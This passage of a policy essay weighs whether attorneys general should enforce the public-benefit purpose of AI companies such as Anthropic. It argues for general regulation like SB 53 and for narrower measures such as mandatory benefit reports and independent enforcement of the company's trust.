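The main reply is that shareholders chose the public-benefit form and knew its limits. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special shares, and new investors could read about the structure before buying. Nobody gave the company money for a charitable purpose, and it pays tax like any other business. On this view, the public has lost nothing that an attorney general should recover.

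This answers a complaint from investors better than one from bystanders, who never agreed to anything. But bystanders mostly need protection from dangerous models, and they need it just as much when the developer has no public purpose. A rule that covered only PBCs would leave out Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies, and would give Anthropic a reason to follow xAI and give up PBC status. General laws such as SB 53 avoid both problems.

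A public enforcer would also have trouble knowing what to enforce. An official who judged whether Anthropic had properly balanced profit against the long-term benefit of humanity would in effect be deciding its strategy. Attorneys general with different politics could reach opposite conclusions about military contracts, open models or the pace of research. Letitia James's remarks about the NRA show how easily a company could suspect their motives.

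In a Fortune article published after the verdict in Musk's case, Gadinis proposed a way round this difficulty. He argued that courts should review how an AI company makes its safety decisions but leave the decisions to the company. A judge would ask whether the company had consulted experts, recorded its reasons, made named officers responsible and checked its own compliance. Judges could manage this, since they already examine a board's process when it sells a company. But Gadinis did not say who would bring the case, and if only shareholders could, the reform would not close the main gap.

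On balance, general regulation is the better way to deal with dangerous AI, and the case for letting an official enforce a PBC's whole purpose is weak. There is a stronger case for narrower powers. Delaware could require large PBCs to publish their reports on the public benefit, and let its attorney general sue if a report were false or missing. As in France, a court could take away the title of PBC from a company that ignored its purpose. These powers would make the title more trustworthy without letting an official choose the company's strategy.

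Anthropic could also do more without any new law. It could amend the trust agreement to let an independent body, such as a university or a safety institute, sue if the trustees neglected their duties. Or it could sign an agreement with an attorney general that required notice before any change to the trust. Notice would be especially valuable because a company that can quietly drop its purpose can escape almost any other safeguard tied to that purpose.
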